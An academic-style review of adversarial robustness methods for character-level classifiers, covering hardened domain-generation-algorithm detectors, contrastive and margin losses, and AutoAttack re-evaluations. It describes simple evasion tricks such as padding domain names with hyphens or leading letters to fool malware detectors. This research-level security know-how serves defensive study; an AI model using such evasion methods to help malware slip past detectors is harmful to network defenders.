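Adversarial embedding noise gained less than half a point on any of the three kinds of misspelling, whereas training with real misspellings gained between 4 and 6. This supports the argument about broken tokens but is weaker evidence about worst-case robustness, because the test misspellings were random rather than chosen by an attacker. The error types that SDBN-h used in training also included all three kinds in the test.

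The experiment also did not include a model trained on randomly chosen misspellings, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributes. That comparison would be informative because random edits supplied about half of the improvement in the LEAF experiments. The selection adds little time. A LoRA training step on 32 sentences took 116 milliseconds without any defence, 163 with embedding noise and 171 with SDBN-h.

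Cohen and colleagues found embedding noise less effective for models that generate answers, and used a third variant, SDBN-p. The language model GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of each training example, with typing errors and paraphrases, and the method trains on the version with the highest loss. It measures each version's loss directly because the changes can be too large for a gradient estimate. With 200 training questions, SDBN-p raised the share of exactly correct answers given by Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, from 47.44% to 69.04% on text with keyboard errors and from 58.00% to 72.84% on clean text. The gap between clean and misspelt text shrank from about 11 points to 4, but the large gain on clean text suggests that much of the benefit came from the greater variety of training examples.

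## Hardening a domain-name classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained on both real misspellings and embedding noise, but tested the model only on random errors. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, combined the two kinds of training for a classifier that attackers deliberately try to evade. The classifier reads a domain name character by character and decides whether malware generated it.

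Malware on an infected computer usually has to contact its operator's server for instructions. Defenders could block a fixed address, so many botnets (networks of infected computers) use a domain generation algorithm, or DGA, which turns a starting value such as the date into a long list of domain names. The operator runs the same algorithm and registers a few of the names. The infected computers try the names in turn until one works. Most look-ups fail because the name is unregistered, so defenders can search for DGA names among a network's failed look-ups.

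The classifier receives only the part of a name that its owner has to register, such as "example" in www.example.com. Drichel and Meyer had found in 2023 that malware could evade earlier classifiers by adding "www." or changing the ending. The data included about 125,000 harmless names from a month of failed look-ups at RWTH Aachen University in 2017, and a similar number of malicious names from 84 domain generation algorithms (DGAs). The researchers trained on five splits of the data, called folds, each with a different fifth kept for testing.

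### An attacker without a limit

Drichel and colleagues put no limit on how much an attacker can change a domain name. HotFlip and LEAF restrict their edits so that people still understand the altered text in the same way, but hardly anyone reads the look-ups that a computer makes in the background, so malware gains nothing from keeping a name similar to the original. Drichel and colleagues argue that hardening a classifier against small changes could give a false sense of security, since an attacker could run the same attack with a larger limit. Their attacker knows all the classifier's weights and needs many different valid names that nobody has registered yet.

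If the attacker can change a name without limit, the permitted set S contains every valid name, whichever name the attacker starts from. A single valid name that the classifier accepts as harmless then makes the inner maximum large for every malicious name. Only a classifier that rejects all names avoids this, so no useful classifier can make the min-max objective small. Hardening can still make particular attacks less successful, and the study measures by how much.

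A domain name is malicious because malware uses it, so changing any number of its characters can't make the label wrong, as swapping words in a review can.

The study's main measure is the false-negative rate, the share of malicious names that the classifier labels as harmless. Under attack, this rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy on malicious names. Before hardening, 19 of the 32 attacks raised it to about 100%. HotFlip raised it to 94.0% by changing one character and to 99.5% by changing two.

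### Turning embeddings back into names

Thirty of the 32 attacks start in embedding space. The classifier represents a name as 63 vectors, one for each character of the longest valid name, and fills unused positions with the embedding of a padding symbol. The researchers perturbed these vectors with PGD, with AutoAttack (a combination of attacks whose parameters are set automatically) and with C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They used two versions each of PGD and AutoAttack, which limit the size of the change in different ways, so there were five embedding attacks.

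The researchers turned the perturbed vectors into a name by replacing each one with the nearest character, using one of three distance measures. They allowed only letters, digits and hyphens, with no hyphen at either end and no pair of hyphens in the third and fourth positions.

Rounding can also put padding in the middle of a name, so the method needs a rule for choosing the name's length. One rule cuts the name at the first padding symbol but keeps at least seven characters, because shorter names are more likely to be already registered. The other tries every length from 7 to 63 and picks the one with the highest loss. Five attacks, three distances and two length rules give 30 combinations. The remaining two attacks, HotFlip and MaskDGA, use gradients to choose characters and replace them directly.

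PGD and AutoAttack can move the vectors far enough that they round to different characters, but C&W's changes are small and often round back to the original ones. When the researchers cut the C&W names at the padding, the names differed from the originals by less than one edit on average, and the unhardened classifier accepted only 10–15% of them.

### Training on names, embeddings or both

Drichel and colleagues compared three ways of hardening the classifier. Embedding-space adversarial training used the five embedding attacks equally. Discrete adversarial training used valid names from all 32 attacks, some of which supplied as few as six names per batch. Joint training switched randomly between the two kinds of batch.

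The training attacks needed a limit, even though the attacker has none, because several of them start at a random point in the permitted range. With an unlimited range, that point would have had almost no connection to the training name. Training with a single fixed limit tends to give less protection at other limits, so the researchers drew a new limit at random for each batch.

The table gives false-negative rates from the first fold. Its embedding attacks limit the total size of the change and round to the nearest character by straight-line distance.

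| Attack | No hardening | Trained on real names | Trained on embeddings | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cut at padding | 80% | 61% | 31% | 29% |
| PGD, best length | about 100% | 94% | 88% | 59% |
| AutoAttack, cut at padding | 99% | 41% | 30% | 54% |
| AutoAttack, best length | 100% | 86% | 97% | 80% |
| C&W, best length | 98% | 25% | 96% | 25% |
| MaskDGA | 99% | 66% | 98% | 77% |

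Training on embeddings often protected better against real names than training on real names did. It did so in most of the PGD and AutoAttack combinations that cut the name at the padding. A likely reason is that these attacks begin with the same gradient steps as the embedding training, so a model that resists those steps is harder to fool before the result is rounded to a real name. Training on real edits worked better in the experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Altinisik and colleagues, where the test attacks edited text directly. The same was true against MaskDGA, which also edits characters directly.

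Embedding training barely helped against C&W, which is a different kind of exception. The attack itself makes very small changes, but with the length search its names were on average 36 edits from the originals. Most of those edits probably come from lengthening the name, which turns padding into letters. Embedding training includes neither the rounding nor the change of length, which would explain the result.

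Drichel and colleagues report that, across all 32 attacks, joint training had a false-negative rate 10.15% lower than embedding training and 3.6% lower than training on real names. Their heat map of the first fold shows that these are percentage points, with averages of about 52% for joint training, 56% for real names and 62% for embeddings. The six C&W combinations account for about 70% of joint training's lead over embedding training. Without them, joint training still has the lowest average, at about 59%, compared with 64% for real names and 63% for embeddings.

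The embedding-trained classifier also shows signs of gradient masking. It accepted only 5.1% of the vectors from one version of PGD, but 98% of the names produced when the researchers rounded those vectors using a different distance measure and searched for the best length. Every valid name is also a point in embedding space, and PGD at its widest setting could reach names like these, so the direct attack seems to have missed damaging points within its range. The length search could find them by comparing actual losses.

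HotFlip still evaded the jointly trained classifier 96% of the time, compared with 99% after training on real names alone. Drichel and colleagues argue that an unlimited attacker who knows the weights will eventually produce names that look harmless, and that a classifier should accept such names. The results partly support this, since the names that evaded the hardened classifier had lengths and characters much like those of real harmless names. But the flip-by-flip results cover only the unhardened classifier, so it is unclear whether HotFlip now has to replace most of a name or still needs to change only one or two characters.

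The researchers also point out that botnet operators rarely have a deployed classifier's weights, and that a detection system can combine its results for several names. If 96% of names evade the classifier, an infected computer that tries 50 names will still set off about two alerts on average.

### Attacks left out of training

Defenders can't train on attacks they have never seen. To simulate this, the researchers trained 13 more classifiers with the joint method, each time leaving out one embedding attack, one rounding method or one of the two direct attacks. They then tested each classifier on the attacks left out of its training.

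Leaving HotFlip out of the training set raised the false-negative rate on HotFlip attacks from 96% to 99%. Leaving out MaskDGA raised the rate on MaskDGA attacks more, from 77% to 92%. It also raised the rate on a set of names that MaskDGA's inventors had produced against a different model, from 48% to 71%. The classifier still detected most of the omitted attacks reasonably well, but many of them were similar to attacks that remained in the training set. For example, when one version of PGD was left out, the other was still included.

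Names from three other generators are a harder test, because no version of the classifier trained on them and the generators were designed to fool other models. Joint training lowered the false-negative rate from 25% to 18% for DeepDGA, but the rate rose from 79% to 80% for KhaosDGA and stayed at 74% for DeceptionDGA. Hardening against 32 attacks therefore gave no protection against these last two generators, which are simpler threats and need no access to the classifier.

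In the first two of five folds, the classifier trained without a version of PGD was much more robust to AutoAttack than the one trained on all the attacks. In one combination, its false-negative rate was 29%, compared with 80%. In the other three folds, the two classifiers were about equally robust. The researchers think that training had settled into two different solutions, one much more vulnerable than the other, and they advise retesting every hardened classifier before using it.

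This instability makes the comparison of training methods less certain. Joint training went badly in two folds, including the first, so its average lead may be larger in other folds. The poor result in the first fold also explains why joint training did worse than either single method against some versions of AutoAttack. But a lead of 3.6 points in one fold is small when a single result can change by 51 points depending on how a training run turns out.

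### Two shortcuts in the data

The successful adversarial names contained a surprising number of hyphens. In the training data, many of the university's harmless names had hyphens but almost none of the malicious ones did, so the classifier had learned to treat a hyphen as a sign of a harmless name.

The HyphenDGA attack replaces about half of a domain name's characters with hyphens at random. It needs no gradients and no access to the classifier, yet in tests it evaded the unhardened model 99.9% of the time. After joint training, it evaded the model 40.0% of the time.

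The second shortcut was length. Almost no name in either class was longer than 35 characters, so the classifier had little basis for classifying longer ones. LengthDGA adds the letter "i" to the front of a name until it has 48 characters. This attack succeeded 96.0% of the time before joint training and 2.4% afterwards. These figures and those for HyphenDGA are averages over all five folds, so they are more reliable than the heat map.

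Neither attack was used in training, but the training attacks had already produced many long names and many hyphens. The result is therefore better evidence that adversarial training can correct a shortcut exposed by its own attacks than that it protects against unfamiliar attacks. The earlier study by Drichel and Meyer searched for such biases using methods that explain a classifier's decisions, but missed both of these.

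### Ordinary detection on a company network

To check the effect on unaltered inputs, the researchers tested the classifiers on data from a network that was not used in training. Siemens supplied about 373 million harmless names from failed look-ups in Asia, Europe and the United States in April 2019, around 17 months after the training data was collected. The roughly 1.2 million malicious names came from 46 DGAs active in the same month.

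A classifier's threshold determines how many malicious names it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The researchers compared the classifiers at fixed false-positive rates (the share of harmless names a classifier flags).

| Measure | Unhardened | Jointly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious names caught, 0.1% false positives | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Malicious names caught, 1% false positives | 89.5% | 91.5% |
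| Average detection up to 1% false positives (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.81335 | 0.82894 |
| Names caught from 27 DGAs added after training | 75.8% | 80.5% |

Hardening improved ordinary detection on every measure. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found slightly lower clean error after HotFlip training, whereas Altinisik and colleagues found losses with word swaps. Correct labels may partly explain the improvement, though Drichel and colleagues attribute it to regularisation.

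Hardening raised detection for 21 of the 27 new DGAs, but more than half of the average improvement came from one, enviserv, where detection rose from 33.4% to 99.8%. Without it, the average gain would be about 2.3 points instead of 4.7. Both classifiers detected fewer than 1% of the names from another DGA, Chaes.

The lower false-positive rate matters more in practice. *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, 2026) treats 0.1% as the highest rate that security staff can cope with. Even at that rate, 373 million harmless names produce about 373,000 false alarms in a month, which is another reason to wait for several suspicious names before acting.

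### Later work and contrastive training

The review by Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez covers 32 studies from 2016 to 2025. About two-thirds of them use adversarial training or add adversarial names to the training data. The other defences use extra information about network traffic or keep updating the detector. The review has no category for contrastive training, but its search terms centred on adversarial methods, so it could have missed a contrastive defence described in other terms.

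Adversarial training looks less effective in the reviewed studies than in Drichel and colleagues' work. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues (2021), retraining raised detection of familiar adversarial names from 63% to 92%, but detection of unfamiliar ones stayed at about 56%. This result is closer to the failure against KhaosDGA and DeceptionDGA than to the results with omitted attacks.

Simple generators can be the hardest to detect. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez (2026), in *The Simpler, the Stealthier*, tested four generators on two standard, unhardened classifiers. CharBot, which changes two characters in a harmless name, evaded the classifiers 76% and 85% of the time. Deception, which imitates the statistics of harmless names, did so 84% and 90% of the time. Both took under two seconds to train. MaskDGA took more than two and a half hours to train and evaded the classifiers at most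 8% of the time.

The choice of harmless training data may affect these figures. The benchmark took its harmless names from a list of popular websites, while Drichel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier trained on real failed look-ups caught over 99% of CharBot and Deception names. Drichel and colleagues also trained their own classifier on failed look-ups, but it missed 74% of the Deception names, so real data alone is evidently not enough.

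DGA names also change over time without any attack on a particular classifier. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained three existing classifiers on names from single years between 2017 and 2025 and tested them on later years. The classifiers missed many more malicious names as the gap between training and test years grew, and training on newer data helped only briefly. Drichel and colleagues had called their classifiers "remarkably time-robust" after 17 months, but they used different models and data.

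Lee and colleagues use pre-training to help their model cope with gradual change. The model first learns to fill in hidden pieces of a name, predict where pieces belong and check their order. None of these tasks is contrastive, and they are not meant to defend against an attacker who searches for the classifier's mistakes.

Researchers have applied contrastive learning to related security problems. Gu, He and Zhou (2026), in *Malicious Domain Detection on Out-of-Distribution Gray Data through Graph Contrastive Learning*, use it on a graph linking signs of malicious activity, where differences between labelled and unlabelled domains make detection difficult. *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection Via Token-Contrastive Representation Enhancement and Multi-Granularity Fusion* (2025) reports detecting 98.64% of manipulated web addresses. That system also uses IP address information,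 so the figure does not isolate the effect of the contrastive term, and a full web address gives a classifier much more text than a domain name alone.

Drichel and colleagues did not test a contrastive loss, but their data suggest that one using only the original names and their labels would reinforce the shortcut that HyphenDGA exploits. Hyphens separate many of the training examples, so associating hyphens with harmless names would help lower the loss.

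Pairing each malicious name with a copy full of hyphens would counteract the shortcut, but someone would first have to know about the shortcut, which the attacks revealed in this study. A contrastive term could still improve ordinary detection, as joint training did, and would take less computation than generating names with 32 attacks.

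## A margin-and-contrast loss tested against adversarial training

Hassanin, Moustafa and Tahtali (2020), in *A Deep Marginal-Contrastive Defense against Adversarial Attacks on 1D Models*, compared a contrastive loss with adversarial training and also combined the two. Their classifier was Char-CNN, the 2015 character-level convolutional network with a 70-symbol alphabet. They tested it on network traffic features and eight text datasets, but used adversarial training only on the traffic data.

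### How the loss works

The network turns each input into a feature vector *f* and computes a score for each class from it. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss depends only on the differences between the scores, so examples of the same class can have quite different features.

The centre loss, which comes from face recognition, pulls them together. It gives each class *y* a centre *w_y*, a vector learned along with the rest of the network, and penalises the squared distance from each example to its own centre:

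$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|f_i - w_{y_i}\|_2^2$$

A network can reduce the centre loss to zero by moving every feature vector and every centre to the same point, which would make the classes indistinguishable. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the centre loss must therefore be combined with cross-entropy. Training then has to balance keeping each class compact against keeping the classes apart.

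Hassanin and colleagues used the centre loss only for comparison. Their own loss is the sum of a margin softmax and a contrastive ratio. The margin softmax subtracts a fixed amount *m* from the correct class's score before computing the probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{y_i} - m}}{e^{s_{y_i} - m} + \sum_{j \ne y_i} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and two other classes have 1 and 0. Without a margin, the correct class gets a probability of 67% and the loss is 0.41. With a margin of 1, the probability falls to 42% and the loss rises to 0.86, so the model has to extend its lead by 1 to bring the loss back to 0.41.

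However, the network can lower the loss more easily by scaling up its scores. If it doubles them all to 4, 2 and 0, the loss with the margin falls to 0.35. The model still gives the same answer to every input, so it is no more robust than before.

The contrastive ratio divides an example's distance from its own centre by its distances from all the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{\|f_i - w_{y_i}\|_2}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y_i} \|f_i - w_j\|_2}$$

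Here *k* is the number of classes. If three centres lie on a line, with the correct class at 0 and the others at 4 and 6, an example at 1 has a ratio of 1/(1 + 3 + 5), or 0.11. An example at 3, nearer to the wrong centres, has a ratio of 3/(1 + 1 + 3), or 0.6. Training lowers the ratio by moving examples towards their own centre and away from the others.

The denominator is different in the paper's complete loss. It omits the 1 and sums the distances from the correct class's centre to the other centres, instead of the distances from the example. (The numerator also refers to the wrong centre, which looks like a misprint.) In the example on the line, the new denominator is 4 + 6 = 10 wherever the example lies, so the ratios become 0.1 and 0.3.

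An example at −3 is as far from its own centre as one at 3, but on the side away from the other classes. The first formula gives the example at −3 a ratio of 0.18 and the one at 3 a ratio of 0.6, while the second gives both 0.3. The second formula pushes the centres apart but does not account for whether an example lies near the wrong one. Hassanin and colleagues do not state which formula they used, or the value of *m*, so nobody could repeat the experiments exactly from the paper.

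### Results on network traffic

The traffic experiments used UNSW-NB15, a dataset for detecting network intrusions. The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD, and each feature could change by at most 8/255 or 16/255. These limits come from work on images and may not make sense for traffic. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Loss | Adversarial training | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
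|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 49% | 40% | 41% | 33% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 57% | 47.2% | 40.5% | 41% |
| Centre loss | No | 31% | 24% | 29% | 27.3% |
| Centre loss | Yes | 44% | 34% | 36% | 31.4% |
| Margin softmax | No | 51% | 41.5% | 38% | 31% |
| Margin softmax | Yes | 57.5% | 35% | 53.8% | 27% |
| Margin and contrast | No | 58.5% | 52% | 52.9% | 48% |
| Margin and contrast | Yes | 65.5% | 58% | 61.2% | 38% |

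Under PGD at 8/255, adversarial training gained 7.2 points over plain cross-entropy, and the new loss gained 12. Together they gained 18 points, almost the sum of the separate gains. The contrastive ratio seems to account for most of the new loss's advantage, since the margin softmax alone gained only 1.5 points. No model combined the ratio with plain cross-entropy, so the margin may not be necessary.

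At the 16/255 limit, adversarial training and the new loss together scored 38% under PGD, worse than adversarial training alone (41%) or the new loss alone (48%). The paper's discussion nevertheless claims that the new loss beat the other losses under adversarial training at both limits.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same problem in image classifiers when they retested thirteen published defences. They report that many of those combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence interferes with the training attack, the model trains on examples that are too easy and has little protection against a stronger attack.

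Gradient masking caused by FGSM training could explain the fall from 48% to 38%. At 16/255, adding adversarial training to the new loss raised accuracy under FGSM from 52.9% to 61.2% but lowered it under PGD. With the margin softmax, it raised accuracy by 15.8 points under FGSM and lowered it by 4 points under PGD. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, whereas a general loss of accuracy would have lowered the FGSM scores too.

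But it is unclear which attack Hassanin and colleagues used in training. They may have trained one model on FGSM examples for the FGSM tests and another on PGD examples for the PGD tests, in which case the two columns describe different models. They also report no spread over repeated training runs. A 10-point difference in a single run could be chance, given how much Drichel and colleagues' results varied between runs.

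Two other figures suggest that the PGD attack was not working properly. The centre-loss model's accuracy rose from 24% to 27.3% when the limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a model's true robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) use this as one of their checks for gradient masking in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. At 16/255, the adversarially trained cross-entropy model also did slightly better against ten steps of PGD (41%) than against one step of FGSM (40.5%). These discrepancies are small, but they show that PGD missed some damaging changes, and it may have missed more against the new loss.

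The table doesn't report clean accuracy either, so we can't tell whether any of the defences made the classifier worse at ordinary detection. Hassanin and colleagues also don't state how many classes the classifier had to distinguish. If it only separated attacks from normal traffic, 52% would be close to guessing.

### The character attack

For text, the researchers used DeepWordBug, an attack introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. The attack can query the classifier and read its output, but has no access to its weights or gradients. It scores how important each character is to the model's answer, then changes the highest-scoring characters, up to a limit of 30 edits.

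There are four ways of scoring a character. The replace-1 score is the drop in the model's output for the original answer when an "unknown" symbol takes the character's place:

$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_i', \ldots, x_n)$$

The temporal head score compares the model's output on the text up to and including a character with its output on the text before that character. The temporal tail score compares the output on the text from that character to the end with the output on the text after it. The combined score adds the head score to a multiple of the tail score.

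If the output for the correct class is 0.90 with a certain letter in place and 0.60 without it, the letter's replace-1 score is 0.30. Scoring every letter of a 200-character text this way takes about 201 passes through the network, compared with 13,800 to test every substitution.

This saving weakens the attack. DeepWordBug scores all the characters once, on the unaltered text, so it cannot account for how the first edit changes the importance of the remaining characters. It also picks the replacement letter at random. HotFlip's beam search takes earlier edits into account and does not choose letters at random.

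Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler ways of choosing where to edit: picking positions at random, and picking those with the largest gradients, which requires access to the model. Against their Char-CNN, replace-1 was by far the most effective method, lowering accuracy by an average of 49% of its original value. The head score lowered it by 11%, no more than random positions did. The head score was designed for recurrent networks, which read text in order, and the Char-CNN is not recurrent.

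### Results on eight text datasets

The datasets cover news topics (AG News), encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia), question topics (Yahoo), customer reviews (Amazon and Yelp) and spam (Enron). In the "Full" versions, the model predicts a rating on a five-point scale, and in the "Polarity" versions it predicts only positive or negative. Each pair of figures is the percentage accuracy under attack that Hassanin and colleagues list, first for cross-entropy and then for their own loss.

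| Dataset | Listed clean accuracy | Random | Gradient | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.0 | 89.3 / 85.6 | 62.3 / 82.9 | 30.8 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 85.5 | 58.6 / 83.2 | 60.4 / 77.0 |
| Amazon Full | 61.1 | 61.1 / 68.3 | 47.0 / 62.5 | 25.6 / 35.5 | 58.1 / 68.0 | 32.5 / 45.3 | 35.0 / 45.0 |
| Amazon Polarity | 95.2 | 93.9 / 88.7 | 84.3 / 93.2 | 46.4 / 61.5 | 91.6 / 93.2 | 70.9 / 84.1 | 73.5 / 89.2 |
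| DBPedia | 98.4 | 95.2 / 86.1 | 92.9 / 95.9 | 74.9 / 98.5 | 95.7 / 97.2 | 88.2 / 88.3 | 88.8 / 93.9 |
| Yahoo | 71.0 | 65.7 / 67.1 | 43.5 / 51.0 | 30.0 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 63.8 | 35.3 / 49.0 | 36.6 / 48.3 |
| Yelp Full | 63.5 | 60.9 / 60.8 | 45.7 / 53.4 | 27.6 / 45.0 | 51.3 / 57.0 | 35.3 / 51.0 | 38.2 / 50.5 |
| Yelp Polarity | 95.3 | 95.4 / 88.6 | 84.8 / 91.3 | 42.8 / 60.5 | 86.5 / 97.0 | 71.9 / 77.9 | 71.1 / 89.0 |
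| Enron | 95.6 | 67.8 / 82.9 | 69.0 / 78.4 | 76.4 / 83.0 | 85.1 / 96.5 | 78.7 / 82.4 | 75.4 / 90.2 |

The new loss scores higher in all 40 comparisons that involve a scoring method. Its average lead is 16.8 points under replace-1, the strongest attack on the original model, and 7.4 points under the weaker head score. Cross-entropy does better only under random edits, where it leads on AG News, Amazon Polarity, DBPedia, Yelp Polarity and, by just 0.1 points, Yelp Full.

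A defence should also be judged against the most damaging attack, which means comparing each model's lowest score on each dataset. The new loss raises that score by between 9.9 points (Amazon Full) and 22.4 points (AG News). If these figures were reliable, they would be a substantial improvement for a method that generates no attacks during training. They would still fall well short of supporting the paper's conclusion that the loss nearly eliminated the effect of attacks on most of the datasets. On AG News, for example, replace-1 still left accuracy at 53.2%.

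### The borrowed baseline

Hassanin and colleagues copied their cross-entropy scores from Gao and colleagues, whom they credit, instead of training the models themselves. All 40 cross-entropy scores in the gradient, replace-1, head, tail and combined columns match the earlier Char-CNN results to the last decimal place.

The eight scores listed for Char-CNN under random edits belong to Word-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads whole words. They match the Word-LSTM results in the same position in the other half of the original table. The correct Char-CNN figures change the comparison.

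| Dataset | Word-LSTM (the listed baseline) | Char-CNN, cross-entropy | Char-CNN, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.3% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Amazon Full | 61.1% | 51.0% | 68.3% |
| Amazon Polarity | 93.9% | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| DBPedia | 95.2% | 95.8% | 86.1% |
| Yahoo | 65.7% | 52.2% | 67.1% |
| Yelp Full | 60.9% | 52.6% | 60.8% |
| Yelp Polarity | 95.4% | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Enron | 67.8% | 85.5% | 82.9% |

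With the correct baseline, cross-entropy leads under random edits on four datasets instead of five. It now leads on Enron but no longer on AG News or Yelp Full. The listed figures make the new loss look slightly worse than it is, putting it about level with cross-entropy on average when it is 3 points ahead.

Even with the right figures, the comparison would not have been fair, because the two groups trained their models separately and Hassanin and colleagues ran their own version of the attack. DeepWordBug can swap, substitute, delete or insert letters. The earlier Char-CNN results used substitution, but the later paper lists all four edits without stating which ones produced its scores. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy under attack. To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers needed to train a second Char-CNN with cross-entropy and attack it with the same program.

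The clean accuracies also belong to the earlier model, and the paper never gives them for the new one. As a result, six of the 48 attacked scores exceed the clean accuracy listed beside them. On DBPedia, the new model scored 98.5% under replace-1, compared with a listed clean accuracy of 98.4%. On Amazon Full, it scored 68.3% after 30 random edits, about 7 points above the listed clean accuracy.

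The new model may have been more accurate on unaltered text. That would be remarkable on Amazon Full, where the three models Gao and colleagues tested had clean accuracies between 61.1% and 62.0%. It would also mean that part of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in ordinary accuracy. Alternatively, the researchers may have tested on a small or unrepresentative sample. Without the new model's clean accuracy, we cannot calculate the attack success rate or distinguish between these explanations.

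On DBPedia, random edits reduced the new model's accuracy to 86.1%, lower than any of the five attacks that chose their positions did. An attack that looks for important characters should do more damage than one that doesn't, as replace-1 did against the original Char-CNN. Perhaps those five attacks chose their edits by querying another model, or perhaps their scores did not identify the important characters in the new model.

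Six of the 32 improvements printed in the paper are also wrong. The AG News improvement under the head score should be 11.4 points, not 1.4, and the Yelp Full improvement under replace-1 should be 17.4, not 12.4. The other four are off by a point or less. Four of the six errors understate the improvement, so they look like carelessness rather than an attempt to exaggerate, but they suggest nobody checked the tables closely.

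### AutoAttack

Neither the traffic nor the text experiments included an adaptive attack, but researchers have retested two closely related losses for images, using attacks far stronger than the original ones.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because weak tests had made many defences look more robust than they were. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the defence as having failed if any of them succeeds. Evaluators don't have to choose settings for each new model, which removes one common cause of weak tests.

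Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with a step of twice the permitted change to explore the whole range. At set checkpoints, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and often stops making progress after a few iterations.

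The two versions maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which can fail when a model's scores are very large. Suppose an image's three highest scores are 10, 4 and 1, with the correct class first. The model gives the correct class a probability of about 99.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the probability is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly that. The gradient becomes zero, so PGD can't use it to change the image.

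The other version avoids this by maximising a ratio of score differences:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z_y* is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the ratio is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or −0.67, and multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets specific wrong classes one at a time.

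The remaining two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The original paper for the exception had used an attack that required much more computation.

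### Two related losses for images

The prototype conformity loss from Mustafa and colleagues has almost the same ingredients as the contrastive ratio, but it subtracts where the ratio divides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}} = \sum_i \left\{ \|f_i - w_{y_i}\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne y_i}\left(\|f_i - w_j\|_2 + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|_2\right)\right\}$$

The two terms in the inner sum correspond to the two versions of Hassanin and colleagues' denominator. One is the distance from an example to the other classes' centres, and the other is the distance from those centres to the centre of the example's own class. For the example at 1 on the line, the loss is 1 − ½(7 + 11) = −8. For the example at 3, it is 3 − ½(5 + 9) = −4.

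Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy at several depths of the network, so that the classes begin to separate before the last layer. They argue that the permitted changes to an image produce a region of possible feature vectors around the original one, and that if the regions for different classes do not overlap, no permitted change can turn one class into another.

The argument is sound if the regions keep their size while the classes move apart, but training does not ensure that. A network that doubles all its features also doubles the size of each region. In the example on the line, doubling every distance lowers the loss from −8 to −16, although the regions overlap as much as before.

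The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss from Pang and colleagues replaces cross-entropy. It fixes the class centres as far apart as possible before training, then penalises each example's squared distance from the centre of its class. For three classes on a circle, the centres would be the corners of an equilateral triangle. Because the centres are fixed, the network cannot collapse them to one point.

Robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, and collecting them is expensive. The loss instead packs the features of each class tightly around a centre, which gives the model many neighbouring examples there and might serve the same purpose as collecting more. Pang and colleagues chose centres partly because losses that compare pairs or triplets of images require many more training steps and can be unstable.

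Both groups had evaluated their defences with some care. Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network. When they attacked their full training loss instead of cross-entropy alone, accuracy fell only to 27.09%. Their model also passed three checks for gradient masking: PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, attacks with access to the model lowered it more than attacks transferred from another network, and accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation limit grew. Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to their own loss and included one that needs no gradients.

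The next table gives Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The last row shows the results for the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

| Model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
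| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

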